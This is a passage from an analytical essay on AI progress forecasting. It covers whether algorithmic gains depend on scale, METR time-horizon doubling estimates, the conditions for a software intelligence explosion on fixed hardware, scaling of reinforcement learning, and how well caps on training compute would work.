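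Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The shape of the relation between compute and horizon matters more. Whitfill and colleagues tested this relation on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, mostly using horizons estimated from other benchmarks. A single power law fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the curve seemed to flatten at the top. When they allowed for flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

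This test can't show whether gains depend on scale, because both families are recent Transformers and the formula treats software efficiency as a multiplier. But if one method's gain grows as a fixed power of compute, the horizon also grows in proportion to compute on a log scale, even with no new discoveries. The two explanations give different forecasts if experiment compute keeps growing but the largest training runs don't. Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that algorithms would keep improving, whereas gains that need larger runs would stop.

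Whitfill and colleagues assumed a steady doubling time of seven months in their projection, but METR's measurements have changed since then. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for METR's 80% horizon. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, but METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

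If a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 doubles every four months, it reaches a working month of about 167 hours in roughly 14 months. That would be the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only tasks that are longer or demand more reliability, and METR would need much longer tasks to detect the slowdown.

The faster trend may not last either. In the AI Futures model's documentation, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that developers achieved it by rapidly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning. They can't keep increasing it at the same pace once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute. He thinks a temporary speedup is more likely than the start of a lasting acceleration, but he doesn't rule out the latter.

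### Could AI research accelerate on fixed hardware?

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. If they did all of it, each improvement might produce better AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. People who expect this to happen without additional hardware call it a software intelligence explosion. It is possible under the multiplier model, because in that model better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.

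Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

- how fast software efficiency grows relative to research effort
- how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable
- how much capability increases with software efficiency

They estimate the first at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. With these values, the condition holds if each additional index point increases research effort by at least 15%.

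For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported becoming about four times as productive while the index rose by 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is too high. They conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but that the effect is growing and could pass the threshold soon.

The 6.5 comes from studies of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithms by assuming that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute, but they caution that the assumption may fail if gains depend on scale. If doubling efficiency raised capability only half as much, the threshold would rise from 15% to 31%. In their extreme model, once S exceeds C, more compute still raises capability but better algorithms don't, so no amount of automated research would be enough.

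This is one reason to expect hardware to limit automated research. Another is the amount of compute that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. The other 90% would be enough for nine more sets of runs at full scale, or 90 at a tenth of the scale. Automated researchers could propose thousands of ideas, but on fixed hardware they could test only a small fraction of them at the scales where scale-dependent gains are easiest to see.

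A METR experiment suggests that a shortage of good ideas could slow automated research too. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work kept producing gains. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer agents may do better. Because the task was small, the experiment also couldn't test how well agents find methods that help mainly in large runs.

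Forethought argues, however, that a new level of compute may let researchers find useful algorithms that nobody could have found before. If an acceleration began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP, there might be many methods to find that were unavailable at 10^27. Researchers have also had little time to explore the current scale. If compute has grown 4.1-fold a year, the largest runs were a tenth of their present size less than 20 months ago.

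This argument widens the forecast more than it raises it. If each scale has its own set of algorithms, the next scale could have more than the last or almost none. Forethought mentions that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that other primates can't. This suggests that scale opens up new abilities, but it is weak evidence that many better training methods remain to be found at any particular scale.

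The idea that researchers would redirect their effort is more directly relevant when hardware is fixed. Eli Lifland, who developed the AI Futures model with Kokotajlo and others, expects developers with vast amounts of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments. Such research might include mathematical analysis or more careful use of results from small runs. The model leaves out this shift in research, which is one reason he expects somewhat faster progress than it predicts.

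Academic groups have long had a reason to look for methods that work with little compute, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about 20-fold progress over a decade at 10^16 FLOP. However, their study concentrated on changes that large models had adopted, so it could have missed methods that help only small ones. Academic groups have also had far less labour than an automated laboratory would have.

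Even without scale dependence, acceleration on fixed hardware is uncertain. The AI Futures model, with Lifland's parameters, estimates what would happen after full automation if only research taste kept improving. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. Scale-dependent gains should lower that share if future methods resemble past ones, but there is no good estimate of how much a change in research direction would raise it.

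### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Nearly all the evidence on scale dependence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in post-training, where their most important recent method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable final answers. Forethought thinks this is probably the largest single source of progress in the last few years.

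Reinforcement learning should work better with stronger models, because a model that almost never earns a reward makes almost no progress, as in the link-following task without short examples. With 64 attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds one time in ten will almost certainly earn at least one reward, while a model that succeeds one time in a million will earn any reward on only about 0.006% of problems. Forethought also mentions several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones.

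This is still only suggestive. Forethought knows of no study that measures the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning at different scales, and Cunningham and colleagues note that most scaling laws for it remain unpublished. A good experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after long stages of pretraining and data selection, any of which could change the result. Much of reinforcement learning's value also probably comes from improving performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

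Even if the method needs a strong model to work, small models may also benefit. Through distillation from a large model, a small model can learn things it would almost never have discovered by trial and error. Estimates that track only the small model's compute would miss the compute used by the large one.

### Limits on training compute

Scale dependence affects how well a legal limit on training runs would work. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so after five years a run at the cap would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. It would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year at that scale, a run at the cap would match one of about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and there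 would be less need to restrict research. Scale dependence also counts against AI 2040, a plan to increase the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress, because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to notice. But a lasting cap would give researchers a strong incentive to find methods that work well in smaller runs, and they could still distil any large models that already existed. A cap would therefore probably hold for longer than the threefold trend implies, but governments would still need to check regularly what developers can achieve below it.
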